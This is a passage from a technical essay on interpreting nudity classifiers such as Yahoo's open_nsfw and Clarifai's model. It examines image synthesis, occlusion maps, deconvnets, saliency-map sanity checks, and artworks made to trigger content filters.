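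This is good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness can come from the network under study. The evidence is weaker for content, because the altered classes still contained the birds and lamps that the generator had been trained to draw. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a unit responds to something that was rare in the generator's training.

All three networks also shared CaffeNet's design, on which the method works best. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet, the pictures got worse as the design differed more from CaffeNet's, and ResNet's were the worst. They suggest that the generator may suit only networks like CaffeNet, or that the gradient weakens as it passes back through so many layers. Yahoo's open_nsfw is a thinned and fine-tuned version of the same ResNet design, as Wolfram also notes, so Goh was using the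 method on the kind of network where it had performed worst.

The generator produced clear images for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place from MIT's Places dataset, but less sharp ones for a heavily modified CaffeNet trained to classify human activities in video. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the modifications or the subject matter caused the difference, since ImageNet mostly shows objects and the videos show people doing things. Open_nsfw also has a different design, and pornography also shows people doing things, so both factors could make its images less sharp.

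The generator draws human and animal faces badly, so if no face appears in Goh's pictures, we can't infer from that whether faces influence open_nsfw. Faces might well affect a nudity classifier's score, and other work has singled out red lips.

Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was. Readers therefore cannot tell by eye which of two pictures the network responds to more strongly, even when one is vivid and the other murky, so the activation has to be reported separately.

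Murky pictures can accurately show what a unit has learned. For many dog breeds, the method produced patches of fur instead of a standing dog. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with this problem, including the school bus and the Irish terrier, moved the typical views of each into a new class, and retrained the network. The new units produced whole buses with wheels and windows, and standing terriers. Typical views had made up only 2 per cent of the school bus photographs, against 31 per cent for table lamps, which had always produced clear images. Pornographic photographs surely vary more in framing and posture than photographs of buses do, so an NSFW unit should produce a blend of body parts even if the method is working perfectly.

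### Random pictures, explicit pictures and landscapes

Goh began by generating images from random codes, which show what the generator produces when no classifier guides it. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* he writes that these images look mostly like abstract art. open_nsfw gave them low scores, though not quite zero.

He then changed the code to raise the NSFW score, and the pictures became explicit. Gizmodo Australia, which covered the experiment at the time, reported that they mostly showed penises. The media scholar Fabian Offert agreed that they were not safe for work but found it hard to determine exactly why, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Peering Inside the Black Box*. The two reactions are compatible, because a viewer can immediately recognise what sort of picture something is without being able to say which curve or colour produces the impression. Understanding the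 classifier requires knowing which details raise its score, and finding out would mean removing parts of the picture and measuring how the score changes.

Goh then generated images that minimised the score. They shared a theme of hills, streams and pleasant scenery, which he calls "pastoral". He had thought that this exercise might be redundant, since a safe image could be any image without pornographic content. Offert had expected noise, but thought most of the images looked like cliffs or dams. Gizmodo Australia compared them to Monet's landscapes. "Cliff" and "dam" are both ImageNet categories, so the generator had learned to draw them, and open_nsfw had learned to recognise them before it was trained on pornography.

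Goh thinks the scenery is probably an artefact of the safe images in Yahoo's training set. UC Santa Barbara's article goes further, saying that the programmers probably used pictures of cliffs as negative examples, and reports that Offert finds the idea likely. It may be right, but the generated pictures aren't enough to show it, because a classifier learns what separates two sets of images. In any broad collection of safe photographs, landscapes would be among the easiest to tell from pornography, while portraits and beach scenes would be harder. Landscapes could therefore have the lowest scores even if they made up only a small part of the safe images. Finding out how common they were would require Yahoo's data.

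### One score from two logits

To explain the landscapes, Goh removed the softmax, the last step of the network, and looked at the two units that feed into it, whose outputs are the logits. The softmax uses only the difference between the two logits, so an NSFW logit of 2 and a safe logit of 1 give a score of 0.73, and so do logits of 12 and 11. A high score can therefore mean strong evidence of pornography or weak evidence that the image is safe.

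Goh interprets the safe unit as responding to hills and brooks and the NSFW unit as responding to pornography, while the softmax compares their outputs. He considers this a fair rule of thumb, because pornography rarely has idyllic country scenes like Thomas Kinkade's paintings in the background.

The order of the post implies that the explicit pictures and the landscapes both came from optimising the final score, since Goh turns to the separate units only afterwards. The gradient of the score is

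$$\frac{\partial p_N}{\partial x} = p_N(1-p_N)\left(\frac{\partial z_N}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial z_S}{\partial x}\right)$$

The bracket shows that every step towards a higher score both raises the NSFW logit and lowers the safe one. So the ascent also removed scenery from the explicit pictures and bodies from the landscapes. The factor in front is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a score of 0.999. Plain ascent on the score therefore nearly stops once the score is close to 1, and the resulting picture may not have the highest NSFW logit.

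Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar with elephants. When they maximised the logits, the images for Indian and African elephants were almost impossible to tell apart. When they maximised the softmax probabilities instead, preliminary results showed distinct patterns for the two classes, which the researchers could not yet interpret. Maximising a class's probability emphasises whatever distinguishes it from the other classes, and open_nsfw has only one class besides NSFW.

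### Are the two units independent?

There is reason to doubt Goh's claim that the two units are independent. Softmax classifiers are usually trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. If Yahoo trained its classifier this way, every training image pushed the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. For an image labelled NSFW that scores 0.7, the push is 0.3 upwards on the NSFW logit and 0.3 downwards on the safe logit.

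Each logit is a weighted sum of the same features from the layer below. Training changes a feature's weights in the two sums by equal and opposite amounts, so their total stays the same. That total is normally small because the weights start as small random numbers, and it shrinks towards zero if training also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, as is common. The safe unit's final weights should therefore be nearly the negatives of the NSFW unit's.

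In that case, pairs of logits such as 12 and 11 would hardly ever occur. The classifier would have a single list of features, some counting towards pornography and others towards safety. Goh's main point would still hold in a modified form, because an image could score high either by containing many features that count towards pornography or by lacking features that count towards safety. Yahoo published the weights, so anyone can check this by adding each feature's two weights and seeing how close the totals are to zero.

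The same arithmetic explains why minimising the score gives a picture of something. In a standard residual network, the features that reach the last layer are never negative, so those that count towards pornography can fall only to zero. After that, the score can drop only if the image gains features that count towards safety. Suppose a random picture scores 0.1, a logit difference of −2.2. To reach 0.001, the difference has to fall to −6.9. If removing every trace of a body takes it only to −3, features that count towards safety have to supply the rest, as scenery apparently did in Goh's pictures.

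### Exciting both units

Goh then tried to excite both units together. Reconstructed from his description, the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum of the logits, which one can also write in terms of their total and their difference:

$$\alpha z_N + \beta z_S = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,(z_N+z_S) + \frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,(z_N-z_S)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each unit counts. The final score depends only on the difference between the two units, so with equal weights this experiment explores what the score doesn't measure. To Goh's surprise, one unit still dominated, but the other contributed enough to produce images "of a very different flavor". Gizmodo Australia compared them to Salvador Dalí's paintings and found them suggestive but not explicit.

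Nguyen and colleagues had encountered the same problem with pairs of ImageNet classes. If "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the ascent produces a bell pepper and no candle. They subtracted a further penalty, proportional to the gap between the two activations, so that neither could grow much larger than the other.

There may be a simpler explanation for open_nsfw. If the safe unit is close to a sign-reversed copy of the NSFW unit, the total $z_N + z_S$ barely changes from one image to another. Weighting the units unequally in that total favours the one with the larger weight. With equal weighting, all that is left to maximise is what remains of the last layer's random initialisation, and the resulting picture would reveal very little about pornography or landscapes. The surreal pictures are therefore the least informative part of Goh's experiment until someone has compared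 the two units' last-layer weights.

### Deserts, towers and volcanoes

The last experiment avoids this difficulty by combining units from two separate networks. Goh paired open_nsfw with places-CNN, the classifier trained on 205 kinds of place. From his description, the quantity to maximise has roughly the form

$$\alpha\,P_c(G(y)) + \beta\,N(G(y))$$

where $P_c$ is places-CNN's response for a category such as "beach" and $N$ is open_nsfw's NSFW response. This too is a reconstruction, and Goh says that the simple combination needed one more tweak, which he left to his code.

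He shows ten pictures for each of eight kinds of scene, five labelled SFW (safe for work) and five labelled NSFW, and prints open_nsfw's score under each picture.

| Scene | Scores of the five "SFW" pictures | Scores of the five "NSFW" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.007 to 0.04 | all 1 |
| Canyon | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Concert | 0.0003 to 0.006 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Coral reef | 0.003 to 0.01 | 0.9 to 1 |
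| Desert | 0.06 to 0.9 | all 1 |
| Museum | 0.01 to 0.03 | all 1 |
| Tower | 0.0007 to 0.4 | all 1 |
| Volcano | 0.004 to 0.05 | 0.5 to 1 |

By Yahoo's suggested thresholds, 36 of the 40 SFW pictures count as probably safe and 38 of the 40 NSFW pictures as very probably pornographic. The scores appear to be rounded to one digit, so a printed 1 can mean any score from about 0.95 up.

Four of the five NSFW canyons and some of the volcanoes scored 1, even though the landscape finding suggests that scenery lowers the score. Other features can evidently outweigh that effect, so a landscape in the background would not reliably keep the filter from flagging an explicit photograph.

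Goh says the NSFW pictures range from garish to subtle. The subtle ones look innocent until the viewer notices explicit shapes "hidden in plain sight". Gizmodo Australia mentions genital shapes formed out of sand and volcanoes. This resembles one of the patterns Nguyen and colleagues found when they combined classes, in which the colours of one object cover the form of another. Combining the goldfish and brambling classes, for instance, gave a red brambling.

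Goh therefore distinguishes his pictures from adversarial examples, in which changes that people cannot interpret change the score. If he is right, the classifier and the human viewer respond to the same shapes. But a viewer who knows where the pictures came from will look for such shapes. Goh's heading for this part is "Synthesizing Pareidolia", after the tendency to find meaningful forms in clouds or stains. Showing the pictures to people who did not know their origin would be a fairer test. Goh also chose favourites to display, so the gallery does not show how often the method produces a convincing hidden shape.

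The deserts are the oddest result. Their five SFW pictures scored 0.06, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, whereas no SFW picture of any other scene scored above 0.05, apart from two towers at 0.4 and 0.1. The explanation depends on how Goh made the SFW row. If Goh used the "desert" unit alone, the scores suggest that something in ordinary desert imagery raises open_nsfw's score. If Goh was also pushing the NSFW score down, the results are stranger still, because the method failed to keep the score low for deserts but did so easily for beaches and museums.

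Sand may raise the score because it is the colour of some people's skin. Nobody has tested this on Goh's pictures, and his other scores give some reason to doubt it. Canyon rock is often a similar colour, but no SFW canyon scored above 0.02. Beaches also have sand and scored no higher than 0.04, though sea and sky may have lowered their scores. The smooth curves of dunes could matter more than the colour, or the two could matter only together. One test would be to run real photographs of dunes through the classifier, then tint the same photographs blue or turn them grey and compare the scores. The upright outline of the tower may explain its score of 0.4, but that needs the same kind of test.

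### What the generator contributed

Goh used the same generator throughout. Random codes produced abstract pictures, maximising open_nsfw's score produced explicit ones, and minimising it produced landscapes. Because the generator's biases were the same in all three cases, they cannot explain why the pictures differ. The shift towards bodies at high scores and scenery at low scores must come from open_nsfw.

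Features that all three sets share, such as their painterly textures, may well come from the generator. The detail within each set may also come from it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture synthesised for "lawn mower" contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. This argument is weaker than it looks when the generator is itself learned. The generator was trained on photographs in which mowers stand on grass, and each number in its code affects the whole picture, so it may be unable to produce a convincing mower without grass.

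open_nsfw might score the landscapes as safe only because of something simple, such as green texture below a pale blue area, which the generator might then complete into a valley with a stream. The explicit pictures are harder to explain this way, because the generator had few or no pornographic photographs to learn from. If it draws recognisable genitals, the classifier's gradient probably had to supply much of the shape. The explicit pictures are therefore better evidence about open_nsfw than the landscapes.

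The generator also limits which safe images the ascent can find. Open_nsfw might give its lowest score to a page of print or a group of clothed people. But a generator that draws faces badly might never produce the group of people, and the ascent would end at the safest image the generator could produce. Repeating the experiment with a different generator, or with a hand-written prior that contains no assumptions about objects, would test this. If green and blue remained but the hills disappeared, that would show the hills had come from the generator.

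Later artworks used similar methods. Elwes's *Machine Learning Porn* (2016) is a twelve-minute video made with Yahoo's model and Nguyen's generator method, in which shapes drift between female and male genital forms. Elwes credits Goh with discovering the pairing, and the credits on Ars Electronica's festival page for the video thank Goh for inspiration. The video confirms that someone else can get explicit pictures from the same combination, but it does not test the generator's influence because Elwes also used Nguyen's method.

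The artist Mario Klingemann used another generator, a large GAN called BigGAN, which he steered towards "maximum NSFW-ness" for a series called "eroGANous". *AI Artists Expose "Kinks" In Algorithmic Censorship* (Bailey, 2018) reports that Tumblr's filter flagged the results. But Bailey does not name the classifier that guided the search, so one cannot attribute the differences between these pictures and Goh's to the generator.

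### Offert's criticism

Offert had already written about the experiment in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017), which takes its title from a US judge's famous remark about recognising obscenity. He calls open_nsfw a literal mathematical model of that remark. Goh's "safe" pictures interest him most, because pornography has no natural opposite. "Not pornographic" covers tax forms, giraffes and clothed people, and people define it only by what it excludes. Offert calls such an idea a non-concept. In his view, Yahoo's model turned it into a positive concept, pastoral landscapes, and so built a specific, undeclared notion of "safe" into a product whose documentation states only that "NSFW" is subjective.

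He is right that the documentation covers only half the problem. It says that the definition of pornography is subjective, which will make a developer think about borderline nudes but not about whether the filter treats deserts less favourably than canyons.

Offert's account of how this happened is less well supported. He writes that the non-concept was made positive to improve the training, which suggests that Yahoo's engineers chose to do so, but nothing in Goh's pictures shows that they did. Any classifier with two outputs needs examples of both classes, and no finite set of safe images can represent everything that is not pornography. If the features entering the last layer cannot be negative, the network will also tend to learn some that raise the score for "safe". A positive concept of "safe" would then appear even if the engineers had chosen their images at random, though they could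 still influence which concept the network learned and how narrow it was.

Offert's other objection applies to feature visualisation in general. Activation maximisation mostly gives noise that people cannot read unless the experimenter adds an image prior. The prior makes the picture express the network's internal state in terms of natural images, so the experimenter has already interpreted the network before anyone looks at the result. He adds that reducing a network's high-dimensional internal states to something visible is itself a kind of interpretation.

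This is a strong argument against treating a Goh picture as a direct view of what the network has learned, but a weaker one against comparing his pictures with each other. The prior was the same for the explicit pictures and the landscapes, and the scores under them are open_nsfw's own output. The prior affects which pictures the search finds and how natural they look, but not how the classifier scores a given picture. Whatever the generator added, the network scores some pictures of sand, rock and stage performances at about 1 and others of the same scenes far lower.

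Offert advises looking at many images rather than letting a single one represent a network's internal state. Goh's five desert images support this advice. Someone who had generated only the first would have seen a score of 0.06 and concluded that open_nsfw classifies sand correctly.

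## Which parts of a photograph a nudity classifier uses

Goh's synthetic images show what changes open_nsfw's score, but not which part of a real photograph, such as one of a swimmer, led a website to remove it. In 2016, Ryan Compton studied this kind of question in a different classifier, an early version of an NSFW model from the image-recognition company Clarifai. In Clarifai's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity*, he looked for the regions of existing photographs that made the model flag them.

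Older programs were easier to interpret. Compton describes *Finding Naked People*, a program from the mid-1990s that looked for large skin-coloured areas and then for long shapes within them that could fit together as limbs. It detected only about half of 138 test photographs of naked people, but anyone could read its rules to find out why it had flagged a picture. A convolutional network has no such rules, so researchers have to run experiments to find out why it flags a picture.

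### Covering part of the photograph

*Occlusion* is the simplest such experiment and needs only black-box access. The experimenter records the score for the whole photograph, covers a small window and records the new score, then repeats this with the window in new positions until every part has been covered. The experimenter then gives each pixel the average result of the windows that covered it and colours the pixels by these averages to make a heat map.

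In this invented example, four windows cover different parts of a photograph that scores 0.90:

| Covered region | New score | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Torso | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Legs | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Wall | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The score depends mostly on the torso. The wall counts slightly towards "safe", since the score rises without it. Averaging blurs the map because, if the torso and leg windows overlap, the pixels in the overlap get the average of the two drops, 0.30, whether or not those pixels affect the score.

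Compton used windows of 64 by 64 pixels on a photograph of the model Lena Söderberg, long a standard test picture in image processing. He covered each window in turn and plotted one minus the NSFW score, which ranks the regions in the same order as the drop in score does. He made another map by scoring each window alone as a crop. Crops full of skin tended to score as NSFW, so this map was red over much of the body.

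Cropping shows which patches are enough to produce a high score, and occlusion shows which patches the score depends on when the rest of the photograph is visible. The two methods can disagree if a photograph has two patches of bare skin and either would be enough alone. Covering one leaves the other, so the score hardly changes. Both patches are therefore pale on the occlusion map, though they are bright on the crop map.

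Compton's text gives a step of 3 pixels between windows, but Clarifai's published code uses 48 and includes a warning that a small step means thousands of requests to the company's servers. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the code would place 25 windows at a step of 48 and 5,625 at a step of 3.

Maps drawn from probabilities also understate changes near 0 and 1. If covering a region lowers a score from 0.999 to 0.99, the colour hardly changes, although the difference between the classifier's two logits has shrunk by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Anyone who has the scores can convert them back into logit differences and plot those instead.

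Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had already covered parts of photographs with a grey square (occlusion) to check whether an ImageNet classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the most probable label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on a wheel. So a picture of what strongly activates a late unit, including one made by activation maximisation, may be a poor guide to what determines the classification.

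Whatever covers the window becomes part of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and Clarifai's code draws an almost black rectangle. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much this choice matters. For each of more than 15 attribution methods, they replaced the pixels that the method rated most important in over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how a ResNet-50's output changed. The method that scored best depended on what replaced the pixels.

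They proved that this happens even when the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and brightness 0.1, and another has weight 1 and brightness 0.9. Setting the first to zero lowers the score by 0.3 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the second seems more important. But adding noise to the first pixel changes the score three times as much as adding the same noise to the second.

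Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off, in that replacements which removed more information produced images less like those the network was trained on. With most replacements, the network still classified the image with high confidence when the whole photograph had been replaced. To address this, they used feature visualisation to synthesise a replacement image that brings the activations in the layer before the output close to zero.

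Black rectangles may be a particularly bad choice for a nudity classifier, because people censor nude photographs with black bars and the model may have learned to respond to them. A simple precaution is to repeat the map with black, grey and blurred windows and trust only the regions that stand out in all three maps.

### From an activation back to the pixels

Compton found his occlusion maps too blurry to show what the model had learned, so he used a *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus had used one to trace a single activation back to the photograph. The experimenter runs the photograph through the classifier, keeps one activation in a layer and sets the layer's other activations to zero. The deconvnet then works back down through the layers, undoing each one in three steps.

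*Unpooling* reverses max pooling, in which a network keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. As the image passes up through the network, the program records the position of each largest value. If the values were 1, 5, 2 and 0, it records the second position, and when the program works back down, a returning value of 4 becomes 0, 4, 0, 0. *Rectifying* replaces negative values with zero. *Filtering* applies the layer's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, which spreads each value back over the patch that produced it. Repeating these steps produces a picture the size of the original.

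A deconvnet picture resembles a small piece of the photograph and emphasises the structures that contributed most to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine image patches that most activated one channel. The patches seemed to have little in common until the deconvnet pictures highlighted the grass in the background.

### Red lips and navels

Compton ran the deconvnet on the Söderberg photograph, on "Barbara", a more modest standard test picture, and on a still of Ursula Andress in *Dr. No*. He concluded that Clarifai's model had learned to treat red lips and navels as signs of NSFW content. He interpreted the deconvnet's output for "Barbara" to mean that redder lips would make the model rate the photograph as less innocent.

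Compton's explanation was that the safe training images probably contained too few red lips and navels. Red lips would then have become evidence of pornography, much as arms apparently became evidence of dumbbells. He proposed changing the training data until the learned features improved, but gave no results from a retrained model.

He argued that the model's accuracy figures would not have exposed the fault, even with 428,271 test images, because the test set had the same gap as the training set. When nearly every red-lipped picture in a test set is pornographic, relying on red lips raises a model's measured accuracy. A larger test set collected in the same way would not help, and the errors would appear only when people began uploading portraits.

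As a check, Compton also ran the deconvnet on explicit photographs. It picked out genitals, nipples and buttocks, which the model was supposed to flag. The result is reassuring, but the check is easy to pass, because these body parts are prominent in such photographs and many methods that trace prominent shapes would find them.

Compton's approach has an advantage over synthesis because it tests a photograph that somebody might upload, so no image prior or generator network could have added the lips. But it can only find features that the chosen photographs contain. Covering parts of Söderberg's portrait would not have revealed anything like the hills and streams that Goh produced by minimising open_nsfw's score. Testing three pictures of women also can't establish how the model scores men or sand.

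### Maps that survive random weights

The deconvnet's pictures look convincing but call for caution because, as Simonyan and colleagues showed, the method differs from the gradient only where the network replaces negative values with zero. There, the gradient passes a signal back if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet ignores that input and passes the signal back if the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*, which passes the signal back only if both the input and the signal are positive.

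| Unit's input on the way up | Signal on the way down | Gradient passes | Deconvnet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A signal of −3 means that raising this unit would lower the activation under study. The deconvnet discards that information, so its picture does not show how to change "Barbara" to raise the NSFW score. The gradient shows which small changes would raise it.

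*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation essentially recover parts of the input image, largely regardless of the class. Its mathematical analysis begins with a three-layer network with random weights. If the conclusion applies here, lips and navels might stand out in Compton's pictures because they are small, sharply outlined shapes.

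Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two tests to check whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though it could only guess on new images. If a map stays the same after either change, it cannot explain what the network learned in training.

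Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. Judging maps by eye proved unreliable, as the results for *integrated gradients* showed. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues did not list the deconvnet among the methods they tested, but guided backpropagation is a modification of it.

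*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images, so the earlier result for guided backpropagation is not final. The researchers combined a digit and a shape in each image, trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared both with a random network. This time guided backpropagation passed, as did the plain gradient. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

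These results would be consistent if guided backpropagation recovers the parts of an image that still influence a trained network's later layers, but doesn't reliably show which class they support. If the deconvnet behaves similarly, Compton's pictures are fair evidence that Clarifai's model detected red lips and navels, but weaker evidence that these raised the NSFW score. He could have tested whether red lips raised the score by recolouring the lips in a set of safe portraits and comparing the scores. Running the deconvnet on a copy of the model with random weights would have shown whether the lips stood out even without training.

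*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied the randomisation tests to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied them to a newer type of image classifier, whose maps changed greatly when its weights were changed. Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but the map may still mark the wrong region.

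### Grad-CAM on open_nsfw

Grad-CAM, the method that *Open-NSFW 2* offers, works on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $y$ is the logit, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

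The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of channel $k$ on the logit. The program adds up the weighted channels at each position, replaces negative totals with zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

On a residual network like open_nsfw, Grad-CAM has an unusually clear meaning: it divides the logit among 49 squares of the picture. The last grid is 7 by 7, and the network averages each channel over the grid before the final weighted sum. Each $\alpha_k$ is therefore the channel's final-layer weight divided by 49, whatever the photograph. Before the program removes the negative totals, the 49 values add up to the logit, apart from a constant.

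But the division is coarse. Each square is 32 pixels wide, so the lips in a full-length photograph fill only a fraction of one. The activations in a square also depend on a much wider part of the picture, and removing the negative totals hides whatever counted against the chosen class. *Grad-CAM* (2016) acknowledges the low resolution and adds detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation. This combination failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so the added detail is the least trustworthy part of the image.

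*Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026), a study of an acne classifier, treats heat over affected skin in such maps as weak evidence that the classifier uses relevant pixels, and heat over hair or background as a warning even if the classification is correct. The same rule suits nudity classifiers. In the swimmer's photograph, a bright patch of sand would be worth investigating, while a bright torso proves little.

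### Logos in the training videos

In 2024, Vieira, Gonçalves and colleagues reported a similar warning in *An End-to-End Framework to Classify and Generate Privacy-Preserving Explanations in Pornography Detection*. Compton had applied such explanations to pornography detection eight years earlier, though they believed their work was the first to do so. They fine-tuned ten convolutional networks and two transformers on three datasets, Pornography-800 (800 videos), Pornography-2k (2,000 videos) and APD-2M (about two million images). They took 20 frames from each video. They then applied occlusion, integrated gradients and other attribution methods to the best convolutional network and the best transformer.

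Models trained on Pornography-2k frequently focused on logos in the frames, unlike models trained on Pornography-800. Vieira and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how much the logos changed the scores. If logos mark pornographic sites in the training videos, they would be a shortcut, much like red lips.

The problem was again hard to detect from accuracy scores. After training on Pornography-2k, VGG19, a convolutional network, scored 93.5 per cent on that dataset's test frames and 96.3 per cent on APD-2M. A ResNet trained on APD-2M had a more visible problem, as its accuracy fell from 99.97 per cent on that dataset to 82 per cent on Pornography-800. Pasting the logos onto safe frames and blurring them in pornographic ones would show how much the Pornography-2k models relied on them.

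The maps did poorly on a numerical test. *Faithfulness correlation* measures how well a map's importance values for groups of pixels predict the change in output when those pixels are replaced, and a perfect map would score 1. For VGG19 trained on Pornography-800, occlusion scored 0.085, the best result for that network, and integrated gradients scored −0.014. Yet occlusion was the worst of the methods on *selectivity*, which measures how fast the output falls as regions are removed in order of importance, starting with the most important. Both measures replace pixels, so Picard and colleagues' objection applies to them too. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect the test, but they give no reason to trust the maps in detail.

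People can misread even an accurate saliency map. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, finds that these maps can help people detect bias in a classifier. But it also cites an experiment in which participants, in some cases, could not tell from the maps whether a classifier had relied on the picture or on its caption. A logo printed across a body could cause the same confusion.

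The subject matter makes such research harder to do and to publish. In *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers*, He, Wilson and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers of pornographic images by accuracy alone and left visualisation to future work, citing the difficulty of presenting sensitive data appropriately. Vieira and colleagues deal with this by giving the classifier the original image but blurring the faces in the copy shown under the heat map. The blurring protects the people shown, but a reader who sees heat over a blurred face cannot tell whether it falls on red lips. Vieira and colleagues also made maps only for images that the models had classified correctly, which would have excluded a wrongly flagged photograph like the swimmer's.

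## Drawings, illusions and artworks that nudity classifiers flag

Compton could examine the inside of Clarifai's network, but most people who use a commercial filter see only its scores. They can still learn about the filter by submitting pictures that are plainly not pornographic photographs and noting which ones it flags. The artist Tom White had a program draw such pictures, guided only by scores.

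### Drawing by score alone

*Synthetic Abstractions* (White, 2018) and an earlier post by White that year describe Perception Engines, a system with three parts. The drawing system limits what can appear on the page. At first it allowed lines or rectangles on a virtual canvas, and later only shapes that a printer could reproduce in about six inks. The objective is a number to maximise, usually the response of several networks to one ImageNet class. The planning system uses random search. It changes the drawing, rescores it and moves towards versions that score higher.

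White's aim can be written, in a form reconstructed from his description, as

$$\max_d\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{E}_t\big[s_i(t(d))\big]$$

Here $d$ is the drawing, $s_i$ is the score from network $i$, and $t$ is a random change in lighting, viewing angle or the alignment of the inks. $\mathrm{E}_t$ is the average over many such changes. White included them because he wanted a photograph of the paper print to score as highly as the digital file. The changes also rule out patterns that work only in one exact position, as jitter does in gradient ascent.

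*From Language Games to Drawing Games* (2020) explains that using several networks guards against images that fool only one. A drawing that scores 0.95 on one network and 0.05 on another averages 0.50, so it ranks below one that scores 0.60 on both.

Random search is slow because each query to a filter returns one score and no gradient. It is practical here because a drawing has few settings (the position, thickness and colour of each stroke), but each design still took many hours and up to thousands of iterations. The method needs only black-box access, so it also works on commercial services.

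Unlike Goh's generator network, White's drawing system learned nothing from photographs, so it cannot add a valley or a stream of its own. But it can draw only flat colours and hard edges. If a nudity classifier relies mostly on soft shading or skin texture, the drawings will not show this and will instead contain whatever else raises the score.

### A tick that outscored fifty photographs

White made his print of a tick using six networks trained on ImageNet. He reports in *Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019) that a photograph of the print also scored very highly as "tick" on seven other such networks. On one of these, InceptionResNetV2, it scored higher than all fifty of ImageNet's validation images of ticks, which are kept out of training for testing. The print is therefore a *super-stimulus*, an artificial input that activates a unit more strongly than natural examples do.

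White compares the print to a Platonic ideal, a purer version of the tick than any real one, but its high score may owe as much to its lack of background as to how well White's system drew a tick. If the scores were softmax probabilities, a photograph of a tick on a leaf would lose some of its score to classes that involve leaves. The print contains little that would count towards another class.

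The seventh network was also not very independent of the first six, because it was trained on the same photographs and its design combines ideas from two of those networks. White's drawing of an eye is a better test of whether such cues carry over. He trained networks on more than a thousand pictures of human eyes and used them to make the drawing. Google's image-labelling service, whose training data he did not know, labelled it "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". But the cues can fail to carry over to another system. Google's service labelled his cello print a cello, while Amazon's labelled it modern art or perhaps an ampersand.

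People could also match the drawings to their classes. White showed twelve students pairs of drawings and asked them to label each pair as chicken, tripod, cabbage or starfish. All twelve labelled every pair correctly. Luck cannot explain that, but a drawing needs much less detail to be identified from a list of four answers than to be recognised without one.

### The prints that three filters flagged

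White then modified the system to maximise the scores of Amazon's moderation service, Google's SafeSearch and Yahoo's open_nsfw instead. The resulting screen prints consist of bright abstract shapes in several layers of ink. Amazon labelled photographs of the first two prints "Explicit Nudity", Google labelled them "Racy" at its highest confidence level, and open_nsfw scored them strongly as NSFW. Bailey reports that Amazon scored one print, *Mustard Dream*, at 92.4 per cent for explicit nudity.

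The three filters agreed because White had optimised the prints against all three. Their agreement shows that the search succeeded, but not that they would agree about a picture made for only one of them, or that they respond to the same features. One pink curve in a print might raise Amazon's score while a dark patch elsewhere raises Google's. White could have tested this by optimising a print against two of the filters and submitting it to the third, much as he did with the tick. He wrote in 2018 that he was not yet sure how well these results would generalise.

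Tumblr's filter, which White did not name as a target, comes closest to a test of this kind. According to Bailey, it flagged *Mustard Dream* immediately. However, Tumblr and Yahoo had the same parent company at the time, so the filter may have been related to open_nsfw.

White also ran about 20,000 screen prints from the Museum of Modern Art's collection through Google's and Amazon's filters. Bailey reports that the filters would block *Mustard Dream* before any of them, with Mel Ramos's *Tobacco Rose* second. This is a weaker result than the tick's, which outscored photographs of ticks, because White compared *Mustard Dream* with art and not with pornographic photographs.
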